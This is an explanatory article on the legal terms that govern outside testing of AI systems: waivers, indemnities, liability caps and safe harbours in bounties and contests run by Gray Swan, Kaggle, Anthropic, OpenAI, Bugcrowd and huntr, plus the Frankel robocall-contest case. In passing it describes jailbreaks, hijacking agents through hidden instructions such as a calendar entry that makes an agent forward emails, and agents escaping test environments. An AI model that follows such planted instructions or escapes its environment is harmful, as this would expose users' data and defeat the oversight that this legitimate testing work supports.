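# Liability waivers in AI bug bounties, prize contests and external red-teaming

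## What is a liability waiver, and who releases whom when outsiders test AI?

A liability waiver, which lawyers also call a release, is a promise not to hold another party liable for specified harms. People usually give it before anything has gone wrong, as a condition of taking part in an activity. Gyms and climbing centers ask their customers for one, and companies that invite outsiders to attack their artificial intelligence (AI) systems often do too. A participant may accept the waiver just by entering a contest or opening an account.

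Attacks on chatbots are a normal part of safety work. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a biological weapon, and then need to know whether a determined person can get around the refusal. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests. Red-teaming is the wider practice of acting as an adversary to find such flaws. When the tester comes from outside the company, the two sides need to agree on who may sue whom if the testing causes harm.

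### Contests, bounties and invited experts

In a prize contest, an organiser offers money, admits many entrants and has judges decide who wins. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests on its website, the Arena. It relaunched the site in October 2026 with a $300,000 competition, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Entrants had to hijack AI agents (models that browse the web or use software on a person's behalf) by hiding instructions in material the agents would come across. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes a Gray Swan contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded at least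 once against each.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for each accepted report of a flaw. Entrants are not ranked, but speed matters. In its public programme for security flaws, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a given problem. Bounties for jailbreaks tend to be more selective. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), testers apply for a place, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access to a model for authorised red-teaming only. Anthropic then pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a similar jailbreak to $50,000, again for approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The top rewards for other kinds of flaw are higher. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported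 in November that OpenAI had raised its maximum to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.

In red-teaming by invited or contracted experts, the company chooses the people. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this. The company decides which risks to examine and looks for people with relevant backgrounds, whether in natural science, law, medicine or adversarial testing. It chooses which version of the model they will see, which may be an unreleased one without its safety measures, and gives them instructions and a format for recording their findings. Such experts usually earn a fee whether or not the model fails. Ahmad and colleagues warn that people who must think like attackers and handle harmful content can suffer psychological harm, and they recommend informed consent, fair pay and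 mental health support.

Bug bounties, prize contests and red-teaming overlap in practice. Kahn reports that, besides its public contests, Gray Swan runs private arenas where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no guardrails. A jailbreak bounty that requires an application and a confidentiality agreement is not fully open to the public either. A tester's legal position therefore depends on the terms they accepted, which are hard to infer from the programme's name.

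### Why a tester might fear legal trouble

Suppose a freelance researcher, Ruth, finds a prompt that makes a company's chatbot answer questions it should refuse, and she wants to collect a bounty for it. To find the prompt, she had to deliberately break the company's rules for customers.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* how this can backfire on someone like Ruth. AI companies' usage policies prohibit jailbreaking, and breaching them also breaches the terms of service. The company may then close the tester's account or sue. In the United States, it might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how well either law fits a cleverly worded prompt,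 and that uncertainty may be enough to make a tester without a lawyer stop.

The evidence for account bans is stronger than the evidence for lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, an image-generation company. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or justification, who was investigating whether its system copied existing work. The precedents they cite for legal action come mostly from conventional computer security. Their closest AI example is OpenAI's allegation, in its defence against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking. Their account of researchers' fears is also based on informal conversations among colleagues, which they call an imperfect sample because it leaves out anyone the legal risk had already deterred.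 Still, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

Companies have since begun to pay for some of the conduct that their policies prohibit, but they permit it only narrowly. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, but it excluded jailbreaks and referred interested researchers to its occasional private campaigns. Anthropic's public bounty also excludes jailbreaks, although the company asks people to email any they encounter. Ruth may still breach the terms if she tries her prompt from an ordinary customer account and has no place in a private programme. HackerOne (2026), which has a commercial interest because it hosts bounty programmes for others, said in January that legal ambiguity was still slowing AI testing.

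### Four legal instruments

If the company admits Ruth to its bounty programme, four kinds of clause that people often confuse may affect her position.

In a *waiver*, Ruth gives up claims against the company in advance. Thomson Reuters' *Release and Waiver of Liability (Potentially Dangerous Activity)*, a template for American businesses, combines a release of potential claims with a promise not to sue and statements that the participant joined voluntarily and accepts the risks. It is meant to protect the company even when the company caused the harm through ordinary negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. If a careless employee leaves testers' bank details on an open server and a thief empties Ruth's account, a waiver that covers such losses leaves her to bear them.

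Courts may refuse to apply a waiver to risks it does not describe. In November 2025 the Colorado Court of Appeals held that a waiver in a gym membership agreement did not protect the gym from a claim by a member who had slipped on an icy sidewalk outside the building. The law firm Clark Hill concludes from the case, in *Are Exculpatory Clauses Enforceable in Colorado?* (2025), that such clauses must state clearly which risks the customer is taking on.

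Under a *limitation of liability*, Ruth can still sue the company, but the clause limits what she can recover. It may cap damages at a fixed amount or exclude some kinds of loss, such as lost earnings. If the thief took $8,000 and the cap is $500, she can recover only $500 from the company.

The Supreme Court of California has described an *indemnity* as an obligation to make good a loss that someone else has incurred. It matters most when a third party brings the claim. Suppose Ruth's prompt causes the chatbot to disclose a customer's medical details, Ruth posts the transcript online, and the customer sues the company. If Ruth has given an indemnity, the company can require her to cover its losses. The company can also indemnify Ruth, agreeing to pay if the customer sues her. The definition in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* covers the conduct of either party or of some other person.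 An indemnity is separate from a waiver, and the Thomson Reuters template makes it optional, so a tester who has signed a waiver has not necessarily agreed to pay anyone.

A *safe harbour* is an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. HackerOne takes good faith to mean, roughly, that the researcher is testing in order to find or fix a flaw, tries to avoid harming anyone and uses the results mainly to improve safety. The safe harbour offered by GitHub, the code-hosting company, is typical. GitHub promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy, and grants a limited exemption from its other site rules. If Ruth's testing accidentally slows the chatbot down for an hour, a safe harbour like this should keep the company from suing her over it. The conditions companies attach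 can weaken the promise considerably.

### What an exception does

Waivers often have exceptions, also called carve-outs, for conduct they do not cover. A typical clause releases the organiser from all claims except those arising from fraud, gross negligence or intentional misconduct. If Ruth can show that her complaint falls within one of these categories, the waiver does not block it, but she still has to prove the underlying claim and her loss.

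Fraud is deliberately deceiving someone into acting in a way that harms them. The company would commit fraud if it advertised a $35,000 bounty it never intended to pay and Ruth spent two months trying to earn it.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025), a standard jury instruction, defines gross negligence as taking no care at all, or as an "extreme departure" from how a reasonably careful person would act. An employee who leaves the server open for an afternoon has probably committed ordinary negligence, while a company that leaves it open for months after several testers have complained is much closer to gross negligence. The definition varies by state. AllLaw's *Gross Negligence and Punitive Damages In Personal Injury Cases* contrasts California's definition with those of Florida, where the test for punitive damages refers to conscious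 disregard or indifference, and Texas, where the defendant must have been actually aware of an extreme risk.

Intentional misconduct, or "wilful misconduct" in many contracts and statutes, is wrongdoing committed on purpose. The company would be guilty of it if a manager published Ruth's home address to punish her for criticising the programme.

Some waivers don't list these exceptions, but a court may still refuse to let an organiser escape liability for conduct this serious.

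### Protection in two directions

The tester and the organiser can each harm the other, so the terms can protect both. The more familiar protection is the tester's release of the organiser. Under the Arena's contest terms, as they stood in June 2025, entrants agreed by entering that Gray Swan would not be liable to them for "any type of damages" connected with the contest or the prizes. Gray Swan's general *Terms of Service* likewise takes effect when a person creates an account or uses the service, so a tester can take on obligations without negotiating or signing anything.

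The organiser's promise to the tester tends to come with more conditions than the tester's release of the organiser. In its public bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, provided that the researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic alone decides whether the researcher did. The Arena's contest terms of June 2025 contained no such promise to entrants. A tester who reads only a document's heading may therefore mistake a release that protects only the organiser for one that protects both sides.

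Which instrument matters depends on who suffers the harm.

| Who suffers the harm | Example from Ruth's case | Who might face a claim | Instrument that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | A thief uses bank details that the company left on an open server | Organiser | Waiver or limitation of liability |
| Organiser | Ruth's testing slows the chatbot down for paying users | Tester | Safe harbour |
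| Third party | The chatbot discloses a customer's medical details and Ruth posts them | Tester, organiser or both | Indemnity, which settles who finally pays |

A third party is anyone who may suffer harm from the testing but has not agreed to the terms. The customer in the last row never gave up any rights, so neither Ruth's waiver nor the company's safe harbour prevents the customer from suing. Ruth and the company can only agree between themselves who will bear the cost. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it commit to supporting researchers who face third-party claims over authorised work, but only for AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. That support may be only a statement that the company had authorised the research, which would help Ruth defend herself but would not cover her legal fees.

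## What do the published terms of AI contests and bounties say?

Ruth could enter her prompt in a prize contest, report it to the developer's own bounty, or submit it through a platform that handles bounties for many companies. Each route has different terms, and she will often accept two or three documents at once. Organisers also revise their terms, so a clause from 2025 may not apply to people who join today.

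### Gray Swan: a one-sentence waiver and a longer contract

As of June 2025, the contest terms for Gray Swan's Arena were a single paragraph, in which one sentence, a release from "any type of damages", dealt with liability. The terms included no exception for fraud, gross negligence or intentional misconduct, and omitted the common qualifier "to the extent permitted by law". Read literally, the release covers both an employee who carelessly leaves Ruth's bank details on an open server and a manager who publishes her home address out of spite, though a court may well refuse to read it that way.

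The waiver is also narrower because it names only Gray Swan, although other organisations pay for many of the prizes and supply the models. In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in March and April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored a prize pool of $171,800. Neither the Arena's contest terms nor the rules of that challenge release any of these sponsors.

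The contest terms do not require entrants to indemnify Gray Swan, but entrants do give several warranties, which are promises that certain facts are true. Each entrant promises, among other things, that they own any copyright in the entry, that they are not revealing anyone else's confidential information without permission, and that they know of no conflicting obligation to a current or former employer. If Ruth developed her prompt while working for a security firm, and knows that her contract gives the firm ownership of her work, she would break her promise by entering the prompt, and Gray Swan might then have a claim against her. She would also be giving Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share the entry for any purpose.

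The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI used almost the same liability sentence in a contest for which people submitted questions, so it is not used only in red-teaming. Organisers may be copying a stock clause. It fits a question-writing contest reasonably well, since the worst likely outcome is that someone doesn't get a prize they expected. But it makes no allowance for Arena entrants, who may spend weeks drawing harmful material out of models.

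Entrants in Gray Swan's contests have probably accepted its general terms of service as well as the contest terms, although Gray Swan wrote the general terms for business customers who buy its services. The general terms, a longer contract last updated in July 2024, take effect when someone creates an account, and the contests require one. For example, a contest that Gray Swan ran in 2025 for the hacker conference DEF CON, with four prizes of $250, was open only to people who had registered.

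Gray Swan's general terms exclude whole classes of loss, including lost profits, harm to reputation and any "breach of data or system security". They cap liability for anything else at $100 or the customer's payments over the previous six months, whichever is greater. Arena entrants pay nothing to take part, so their cap would normally be $100. If a thief used Ruth's bank details to take $8,000, she would recover nothing under the contest terms. Under the general terms, she would recover at most $100, or nothing if the exclusion for data breaches applied. The general terms also make no exception for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Only the two sides' indemnities are exempt from the limits.

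Those indemnities are uneven. Gray Swan agrees to cover customers if an outsider claims that its service infringes American intellectual property rights. Customers agree to cover Gray Swan if an outsider claims that their data or the model's output infringes such rights, and also against claims based on their own negligence, wilful misconduct or unauthorised use of the service. The contract mentions "wilful misconduct" only in the customers' indemnity, so the term does not limit Gray Swan's protection.

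It is unclear how Gray Swan's general terms apply to an attack that the company has invited. They make customers responsible for keeping a model's output lawful and forbid offensive or obscene activity, but Arena entrants compete to produce output of this kind. If an outsider sued over a transcript, Gray Swan would have trouble arguing that Ruth's attempt was unauthorised, because it had offered her money to make it. Still, neither the general terms nor the contest terms settle which prevails in a conflict, and the general terms have a clause making them the whole agreement on their subject. The general terms also specify Pennsylvania law and the courts of Pittsburgh, while the contest terms specify no governing law.

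Gray Swan's confidentiality terms are fairly lenient. Its June 2025 rules barred entrants from discussing or sharing jailbreaks until it had awarded all the prizes for a challenge, unless that challenge had its own rule. In the challenge with the UK institute, entrants had to wait until 30 days after the event to discuss what they had found.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026, but there is no public sign of whether it rewrote the waiver. Its relaunch notice, in *Latest News*, covers the new design and the prize pool but does not mention liability. Kahn's article does not mention liability either, but it describes a change in the rules of conduct. In June 2025 Gray Swan prohibited entrants from using automated tools to generate or submit jailbreaks. Now a human participant must drive each AI agent under test, and anyone who ignores an agent while it misbehaves is barred from that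 competition and later ones.

The new rule reflects a risk that hardly existed when entrants were attacking chatbots. An agent can take actions, so one that broke out of its test environment might reach other people's systems. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the company attacks its own simulated environments to see whether an agent could escape, and watches for signs that one has. The only penalty Kahn mentions for an inattentive entrant is exclusion. But an entrant who accepts a duty to supervise an agent and then walks away also makes it easier for an injured outsider to argue that the entrant was careless.

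### Kaggle: a narrow waiver and a broad indemnity

In August 2025 OpenAI held a red-teaming contest on Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions. OpenAI offered $500,000 for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The model can run on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025), so entrants could attack a copy on their own machines, outside OpenAI's control.

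Entrants in OpenAI's red‑teaming contest could use any method except retraining the model or altering its parameters, according to a participant's copy of the contest overview, *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025). Topics of interest included sabotage, such as corrupting files, and destructive use of software tools. Judges awarded more points for findings that showed more severe harm to more people, so entrants had a reason to look for dangerous behaviour. The contest drew 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, and had ten prizes of $50,000.

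The overview contains no liability clause, and neither account reproduces the legal rules that entrants accepted. The best available guide is an older set of Kaggle's general rules, which the trading firm Optiver used for a forecasting contest in 2021. HeroX's *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction* reprints them in full. They show what a Kaggle entrant could be asked to accept, but not necessarily what OpenAI's entrants accepted, because Kaggle may have changed its rules in the four years between the two contests and each sponsor can add its own specific rules.

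Under section 17 of those rules, entrants release the organisers from liability for only three kinds of problem:

- a malfunction or other problem with the competition website;
- an error in collecting, processing or retaining a submission;
- a misprint or similar error in announcing a prize or the winners.

The next section adds that the organisers are not responsible for lost or late entries and various network failures. These exclusions are modest, so an entrant whose bank details leaked, or whose sponsor refused to pay a prize it had plainly awarded, would still have a claim. The item on "processing" submissions is the most open to dispute, because processing might include scoring.

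The indemnity in the same section is far wider. Entrants agree, as far as the law permits, to cover any losses that result from their "acts, defaults or omissions". They also agree to defend the organisers against a list of claims and to pay reasonable lawyers' fees. Some items on the list involve wrongdoing, such as infringing a copyright, making a misrepresentation or breaking the rules, but one covers any claim by an outsider that relates to the entrant's involvement in the competition, and another covers losses arising from participation itself.

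Suppose Ruth had entered a red-teaming contest under these rules and her write-up included a transcript in which the model described a real person's medical history. If that person sued the sponsor, the sponsor could ask Ruth to pay for its defence, whether or not she had been careless. The indemnity would also cover Kaggle and the parent companies and affiliates of both Kaggle and the sponsor. The rules do not cap what she might owe, and the organisers do not indemnify her in return.

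Gray Swan's contest terms waive the entrant's own claims but don't make the entrant pay for anyone else's. Kaggle's rules leave entrants most of their claims but require them to indemnify the organisers when outsiders sue. Kaggle's approach could be riskier for somebody with modest savings. A waiver leaves Ruth with at most the loss she has already suffered, while an indemnity could make her responsible for a loss of any size.

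Kaggle's warranties also seem poorly suited to a red-teaming contest. Entrants promise that a submission defames nobody, infringes nobody's privacy and breaks no American or foreign law. That is easy to promise about a program that forecasts share prices, but harder about a submission meant to document a model's worst output, which may include false statements about real people or private data. OpenAI could have dealt with this in its specific rules, for example by telling entrants to remove such details.

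The 2021 rules specified Dutch law and the courts of Amsterdam, where Optiver has its address. The contract is between the entrant and the sponsor, and Kaggle describes itself as the sponsor's contractor, not a party to the contract. OpenAI, a Californian company, would have had little reason to keep the Dutch clause.

Neither contest required entrants to keep their own findings secret long-term. Under the 2021 rules, entrants had to protect the competition data and could not share code privately with other teams, but they made their submissions "not in confidence". OpenAI told red-teamers to keep their findings in private datasets until the deadline and encouraged them to release their tools publicly under a permissive licence.

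### Bounties run by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic requires far more secrecy from the testers in its $35,000 jailbreak bounty. Under the programme description of 16 March 2026, people who sign the confidentiality agreement may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need express permission to reveal anything else, including the test questions, other participants' identities and any jailbreak they have found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may store, share and publish whatever testers submit, indefinitely and "without further obligation".

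The programme covers only jailbreaks that get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens for harmful material. Testers report ordinary software flaws, such as a badly configured server, under a different policy. Anthropic has discretion over how much to pay for a jailbreak and uses an internal scale for detail and accuracy.

The public description contains no waiver, limitation of liability, indemnity or choice of law, but any of these could still apply to Ruth. The confidentiality agreement isn't public and could easily include all four. She would also join through HackerOne, which hosts the programme, and open a developer account with Anthropic, and either step may add further terms. Before signing, she could ask Anthropic for the complete set of terms and check whether they make her responsible for claims by outsiders.

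OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 26 March 2026, covers abuse and safety risks that don't count as conventional security flaws. It excludes jailbreaks but covers some conduct that companies normally punish. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, testers may report ways to bypass OpenAI's controls on automated use or evade an account suspension. They may also report text that hijacks an agent and makes it leak a user's sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time.

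Some of the risks in scope involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Testers looking for these risks must comply with the terms of service of any third party involved.

Suppose Ruth suspects that an instruction hidden in a shared calendar could make ChatGPT forward a user's private emails. Another company runs the calendar service, and its terms prohibit security testing. OpenAI's invitation does not permit her to attack that company's servers, and OpenAI has no power to permit it. The requirement that an attack work half the time adds to the problem, because she would have to attack repeatedly to produce the evidence. She could probably demonstrate the same weakness with a test calendar on her own server instead.

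The rule makes the tester responsible for checking permission. It may also affect who pays if something goes wrong. If Ruth broke the calendar company's terms, she would also have gone outside OpenAI's scope, and she could lose her reward and perhaps any protection that depends on following the rules.

The boundary between OpenAI's two public bounties is less risky for testers. A flaw that gives users access to data or features beyond their permissions belongs in the older Security Bug Bounty, which had rewarded 409 reports since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But OpenAI's staff can move reports between the programmes, so a tester who picks the wrong one should not lose out for that reason alone.

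Press accounts of the launch describe what testers may report, but not a release, an indemnity or a choice of law. Both bounties run on Bugcrowd, so a tester's legal position also depends on Bugcrowd's terms.

### Bugcrowd and huntr: the platforms' own terms

Everyone who registers a username with Bugcrowd accepts its *Standard Disclosure Terms*. Under the version that applied in June 2026, the company whose system is being tested writes a "program brief", which overrides the standard terms wherever the two differ. So the brief for OpenAI's safety bounty would override any rules below that conflict with it.

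Testers may attack only the systems that the brief lists. They must not impair a system's availability or integrity, and they must stop using automated tools immediately if it slows down. Bugcrowd also refuses reports of network attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and findings that come mainly from tricking people. If Ruth's script slowed a chatbot for paying users, what she did after noticing would matter a good deal. Bugcrowd tells researchers that the more closely they follow the rules, the better it can protect them "if a difficult situation escalates", but that is not a promise to defend them or pay their costs.

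On Bugcrowd, every submission is the confidential information of the company concerned unless the brief provides otherwise, and Bugcrowd's disclosure policies apply even to reports that are duplicates or out of scope. A tester who submits a jailbreak to a bounty that excludes jailbreaks might therefore earn nothing and still lose the freedom to publish it. Bugcrowd recommends that researchers who want to keep their disclosure rights over an out-of-scope problem report it directly to the company. Testers also assign the rights in their results to Bugcrowd.

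Bugcrowd's standard terms address liability only for unauthorized use of an account. Bugcrowd is not liable for the account holder's resulting losses, but the account holder may be liable for losses that Bugcrowd or others suffer. The terms contain no general release or indemnity and do not specify a governing law. However, they incorporate Bugcrowd's separate terms of service, where such clauses would normally appear.

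Most testers never see the contract between Bugcrowd and the companies that hire it. Under Bugcrowd's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2025), in force from January to August of that year and since replaced, each customer authorised Bugcrowd's researchers to access the target systems and try to defeat their security. The customer also agreed that this contract would override any conflicting terms of use that a researcher had to accept to reach those systems.

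That clause addresses Ruth's main difficulty, which is that she has to break a company's ordinary usage policy to do the testing the company wants. The customer agreed in advance to set that policy aside for the testing. Ruth was not a party to the contract, so she might not have been able to enforce the clause herself, but it would still have helped her show that the company had authorised her work. The authorisation covered only what the testing required, and a customer could not validly grant access to systems that belonged to someone else. Bugcrowd also described researchers as independent contractors whom it neither controlled nor supervised, which would make it harder for an outsider harmed by a researcher's mistake to hold Bugcrowd responsible.

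The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks runs Huntr, a bounty programme for AI security flaws. Huntr is unusual in publishing its liability clauses in the same document as its rules for testers. Under its *Participation Terms*, as of June 2026, neither side is liable to the other for indirect, incidental, special or punitive damages. The terms also cap Huntr's total liability at the amount it had to pay out under the programme in the previous twelve months. These limits do not apply to damage caused by wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

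Suppose Ruth has earned $1,500 from huntr over the past year, and a thief then steals $8,000 from her using bank details the company left exposed. The clause does not make clear whether the cap is based on payments to her or to all contributors. If it means payments to her, she can recover at most $1,500 for ordinary negligence. If the company had ignored warnings about the exposed data for months, she could argue that this was gross negligence, which is exempt from the cap, and claim the full $8,000. Under the same reading, a newcomer who had earned nothing could recover money only through this exception.

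Among these programmes' public documents, only Huntr's terms state the usual exceptions for wilful misconduct and gross negligence. They do not list fraud separately, although deliberate fraud would presumably count as wilful misconduct. The exceptions apply to both parties, so if Ruth commits wilful misconduct, she loses her own protection against a claim for indirect losses. That could matter to someone whose job is to cause failures on purpose.

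The rest of the terms favour huntr. They cap only the company's liability, and no limit applies to the contributor's indemnity. Contributors must cover losses and lawyers' fees connected with, for instance, false information they provided, their breach of any law, a claim that their contribution infringes a copyright, or a dispute between them and huntr. Under a literal reading, Ruth could sue over her stolen $8,000, win, and then owe huntr its costs of defending the case. A court seems unlikely to allow that, but the clause might deter her from suing.

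Contributors may not disclose a contribution to any third party. They keep a right to use it for non-commercial research and education, though publishing such research would probably require disclosing the contribution. California law applies, and disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County after 30 days of attempted negotiation.

### The clauses side by side

In the table below, "not stated" means that the public document doesn't include the information. Most of these gaps concern Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties, whose public documents cover what testers may attack but not who bears the losses. The full terms may well cover the missing points. Anthropic's testers sign an agreement that outsiders can't see, OpenAI's contest on Kaggle had separate legal rules, and Bugcrowd's standard terms refer to further documents.

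| Programme and date of terms | Who is released | Exceptions | Who indemnifies whom | Governing law | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, Arena contest terms, June 2025 | Gray Swan, from "any type of damages" | None stated | Not stated | Not stated | No sharing of jailbreaks until all prizes are awarded, unless a challenge sets another rule |
| Gray Swan, general terms, July 2024 | No full release; some losses excluded and the rest capped | Indemnities only | Each side covers the other for some intellectual property claims; customer also covers negligence, wilful misconduct and unauthorised use | Pennsylvania | Mutual, for five years; longer for trade secrets |
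| Kaggle general rules, 2021 contest, reprinted by HeroX | Sponsor, Kaggle and affiliates, for site faults, processing errors and misprints | None stated | Entrant covers sponsor, Kaggle and affiliates, including against outsiders' claims | Netherlands, in that contest | Competition data protected; submissions not made in confidence |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b contest overview, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Findings private until the deadline |
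| Anthropic, jailbreak bounty, March 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Almost everything, even after a fix |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026, as described by Help Net Security | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; Bugcrowd's default applies unless the brief changes it |
| Bugcrowd, standard terms, June 2026 | Bugcrowd, for unauthorised use of a tester's account | None stated | Not stated | Not stated | All submissions, unless the brief provides otherwise |
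| Huntr, June 2026 | No full release; both sides protected from indirect losses, and huntr's liability capped | Wilful misconduct, gross negligence and the contributor's indemnity | Contributor covers Palo Alto Networks and affiliates | California | No disclosure of contributions to third parties |

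## Does a contest waiver hold when an entrant says the judging was unfair?

An entrant who loses a contest may want to sue over the judging alone. Organisers often try to prevent this with two clauses, in which entrants accept the judges' decisions as final and release the organiser from liability. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI used both in their question-writing contest. *Frankel v. United States*, a case about a government contest to stop nuisance telephone calls, shows how the clauses can work in court.

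### The Robocall Challenge

In October 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, offered $50,000 for the best way to block robocalls, which are automated sales calls. Under the official rules, published in the FTC's *Robocall Challenge* (2012), half of each entry's score depended on whether the proposal would work, a quarter on ease of use and a quarter on how feasible it would be to deploy. The entry with the highest overall score would win the prize.

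David Frankel, who later represented himself in court, proposed that telephone carriers keep records of the calls they handled. When a consumer complained about a robocall, investigators would use those records to trace it back through each carrier to the caller, whom the FTC could pursue.

The FTC received nearly 800 entries. According to the trial judge in *Frankel v. USA* (Wheeler, 2015), an administrator removed the plainly deficient ones and sent 268 to three expert judges. The judges kept about 115, all of which proposed to filter calls, and scored seven finalists. Two tied for first place and received $25,000 each. Frankel's entry did not use filtering, so the panel dropped it without scoring it.

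Wheeler thought the number of entries may have overwhelmed the judges. The Department of Justice's *Brief of the United States*, filed in the later appeal, says instead that each judge read every entry that reached the panel, and that the judges together concluded that call tracing would not work. An entry that failed on that criterion lost half the available marks and could not win, so there was no point in scoring it.

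Frankel learned that one judge had given his entry the same score as the winners, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The government replied that the score was preliminary, given when the judge had read only a handful of entries. Government Executive's *How the Government’s Quest to Block Robocalls Ended Up In Court* (2016) also quoted the argument that Frankel's entry deserved the higher score under the published criteria.

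### Two clauses and a way around them

By entering, Frankel agreed that the judges' decisions were "binding and final in all matters" relating to the competition. A clause like this discourages a court from judging the entries again. He also released the FTC from "any and all claims, expenses, and liabilities" arising from his participation. This release was much wider, covering negligence, property damage and death as well as complaints about the result. The rules also excluded liability for "technical or human error" in running the contest. They required entrants to indemnify the FTC, but no outsider had sued, so the case did not test that promise.

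Frankel accepted that he had read and agreed to the rules. He argued instead that the FTC could no longer hold him to either clause if it had committed a material breach, meaning a failure serious enough to deprive the other party of what they reasonably expected from the contract.

Frankel alleged that the FTC had broken its own rules by never scoring his entry, because criteria with percentage weights implied that every entry would get a score. He also argued that neither winning proposal blocked calls. The contest website defined blocking as preventing the phone from ringing, and both winners would let it ring once or for part of a ring. The government pointed out that Frankel's own system depended on people receiving robocalls and complaining about them.

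Wheeler held that Frankel could overcome the two clauses only by showing a material breach in the form of fraud, bad faith, gross mistake or irregularity. The clauses would be useless to an organiser if a disappointed entrant could remove them just by alleging a broken rule, but without any exception an organiser could ignore its published criteria and give the prize to a friend. In July 2015 Wheeler granted the government summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

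Frankel's own admissions weakened his case considerably. After questioning all three judges under oath, he conceded that he had found no evidence of bad faith, malicious intent or fraud. Wheeler treated him as having conceded the other grounds too. However, the written admission the government quoted does not mention gross mistake or irregularity, and Frankel argued on appeal that the judging had been irregular.

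The outcome can depend on whether a mistake or irregularity is enough on its own to overturn a result. The older federal cases that Wheeler cites require one that implies bad faith or a failure to exercise honest judgement. On that reading, the result stands even if a judge makes a serious but honest error.

### What the appeal court affirmed

On 1 December 2016, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Frankel on two points, according to *Federal Circuit Year-in-Review 2016* (Ward, Ward et al.).

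Frankel asked the court to order the FTC to rescore the contest. A company that loses a bid for government business can challenge the award, but the court held that a prize competition is not a procurement contract, so Frankel had no standing to bring that kind of challenge.

The court affirmed that the contest's limitation of liability clause barred Frankel's other claim, for breach of contract, because he had not shown "fraud, irregularity, intentional misconduct, gross mistake, or lack of good faith". The clause was a waiver despite its title, since it released the FTC from all liability connected with the prizes or the contest.

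The court took its list of exceptions from a 1992 Alabama case against the oil company BP. The FTC's rules had only a narrower exception, which said that limits on liability for gross negligence, intentional acts, death or bodily injury would not apply in places where such limits were illegal. The court was therefore willing to recognise exceptions that the organiser had not written down, which is encouraging for entrants in contests like Gray Swan's, whose June 2025 terms listed no exceptions.

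Frankel's argument about irregularity failed because the rules never expressly required the judges to score every entry. Ward and colleagues report that, in the court's view, this left the judges free to proceed "in the manner they thought best". According to Justia's summary of *Frankel v. United States* (2016), the waiver bars any other contract claim based on the judging process. But because the court found that the judges had not broken a rule, it did not have to decide whether an honest judge who ignores an explicit rule commits an "irregularity".

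Entrants have sometimes done better when the result depended on counting. In *Holt v. Wilson*, a 1932 Texas case that the Department of Justice discusses, contestants competed to sell newspaper subscriptions. The runner-up complained that the winner had received credit for subscriptions submitted after the deadline, and a jury agreed that they were late. The organiser relied on a rule giving him the "absolute and final" decision on any question, but the court held the rule void because it denied contestants access to the courts. The government argued that *Holt* was irrelevant to Frankel because it involved no expert panel's opinion. That distinction seems sensible, since a court can check a date without expertise in telephone networks.

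An organiser with an effective waiver may still face a long lawsuit. Frankel sued in August 2013, and the case lasted more than three years. In *Carlini v. United States Rubber Co.* (1967), a Michigan court refused to dismiss a claim even though the rules made the judges' decisions final, because evidence might later reveal a gross mistake.

Frankel complained only about the judging. His case involved no injury, stolen data or damaged computers, so it is weak evidence of whether the same waiver would bar claims for those harms.

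### The statute on federal prize competitions

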